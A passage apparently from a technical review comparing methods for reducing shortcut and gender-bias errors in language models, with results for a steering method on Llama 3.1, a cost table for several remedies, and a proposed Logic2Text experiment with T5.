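The correction itself changes only the final scores for "Yes" and "No", so the method reads the internal representations but doesn't alter them.

With Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and 16 diseases for which gender is irrelevant, the method corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and made 1.3% of the correct answers wrong, a net gain of 201 correct answers out of roughly 17,000. On the part of the data where all three methods could run, its net gain was 146 answers, compared with 3 for contrastive activation addition and 19 for FairSteer.

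Swapping the patient's gender changed 25.1% of the answers before the correction and 21.5% after it, a modest improvement. The share fell from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension but rose for two other diseases. Sakib and colleagues found that their method corrected 19.8% of the errors that depended on gender and 4.9% of the others, so it does seem to act on the shortcut. But there is no causal argument for why it should, and the same rule might not work for another feature. The method also requires a fixed set of answers, so it can't be used when the model has to write sentences.

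### Costs and assumptions

The table compares these methods with the two remedies of Liu and colleagues.

| Method | What the developer needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | A parser for the input and access to the network | One training run |
| Header replacement | Training pairs in which a header also appears in the sentence | Longer training |
| MMD penalty | Labels, the value of the shortcut in every example, and the causal graph | A training run for each penalty strength |
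| Hidden confounder | Lists of the names each sentence uses and omits | Training a generator and a selector, then writing several candidates |
| Averaging over edits | The shortcut, all its values, and a reliable editor | One edit and one prediction per value for every input |
| Symbols for names | A task in which names don't affect the answer, and a way to find them | Rewriting every training and test input |
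| Compressing the update | Weights from before and after fine-tuning, and labelled examples to choose the size | One decomposition and a series of tests |
| Trajectory-guided steering | Access to every layer, a fixed set of answers, and labelled examples to tune it | An extra pass through the model for every input |

The mask and header replacement benefit from the exact grammar of logical forms. Software can find operators and headers without error, and nobody has to list the pairs that might act as shortcuts. Biographies have no such grammar, so Matton and colleagues needed a large language model to change the gender in them.

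The extra computation also comes at different times. Adding five edited copies per original makes the training set six times as large but doesn't slow the finished model. Averaging over three opinions triples the number of predictions for as long as the model is in use. It can still take less computation overall for someone with few inputs, and it may be the only option for someone who can reach the model only through a paid service. Such a user would have to weight the opinions equally if the service doesn't provide the probability of the input text.

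Of the methods here, replacing headers with typed symbols looks the most promising for Logic2Text, and it could be combined with the mask. A simple test would be to train one T5 on ordinary forms and another on the same number of forms with symbols, then have both write sentences for LCD. If the second model still attached "highest" to the wrong symbol, the word's association with particular headers couldn't be the cause, and the error would have to come from misreading the brackets.
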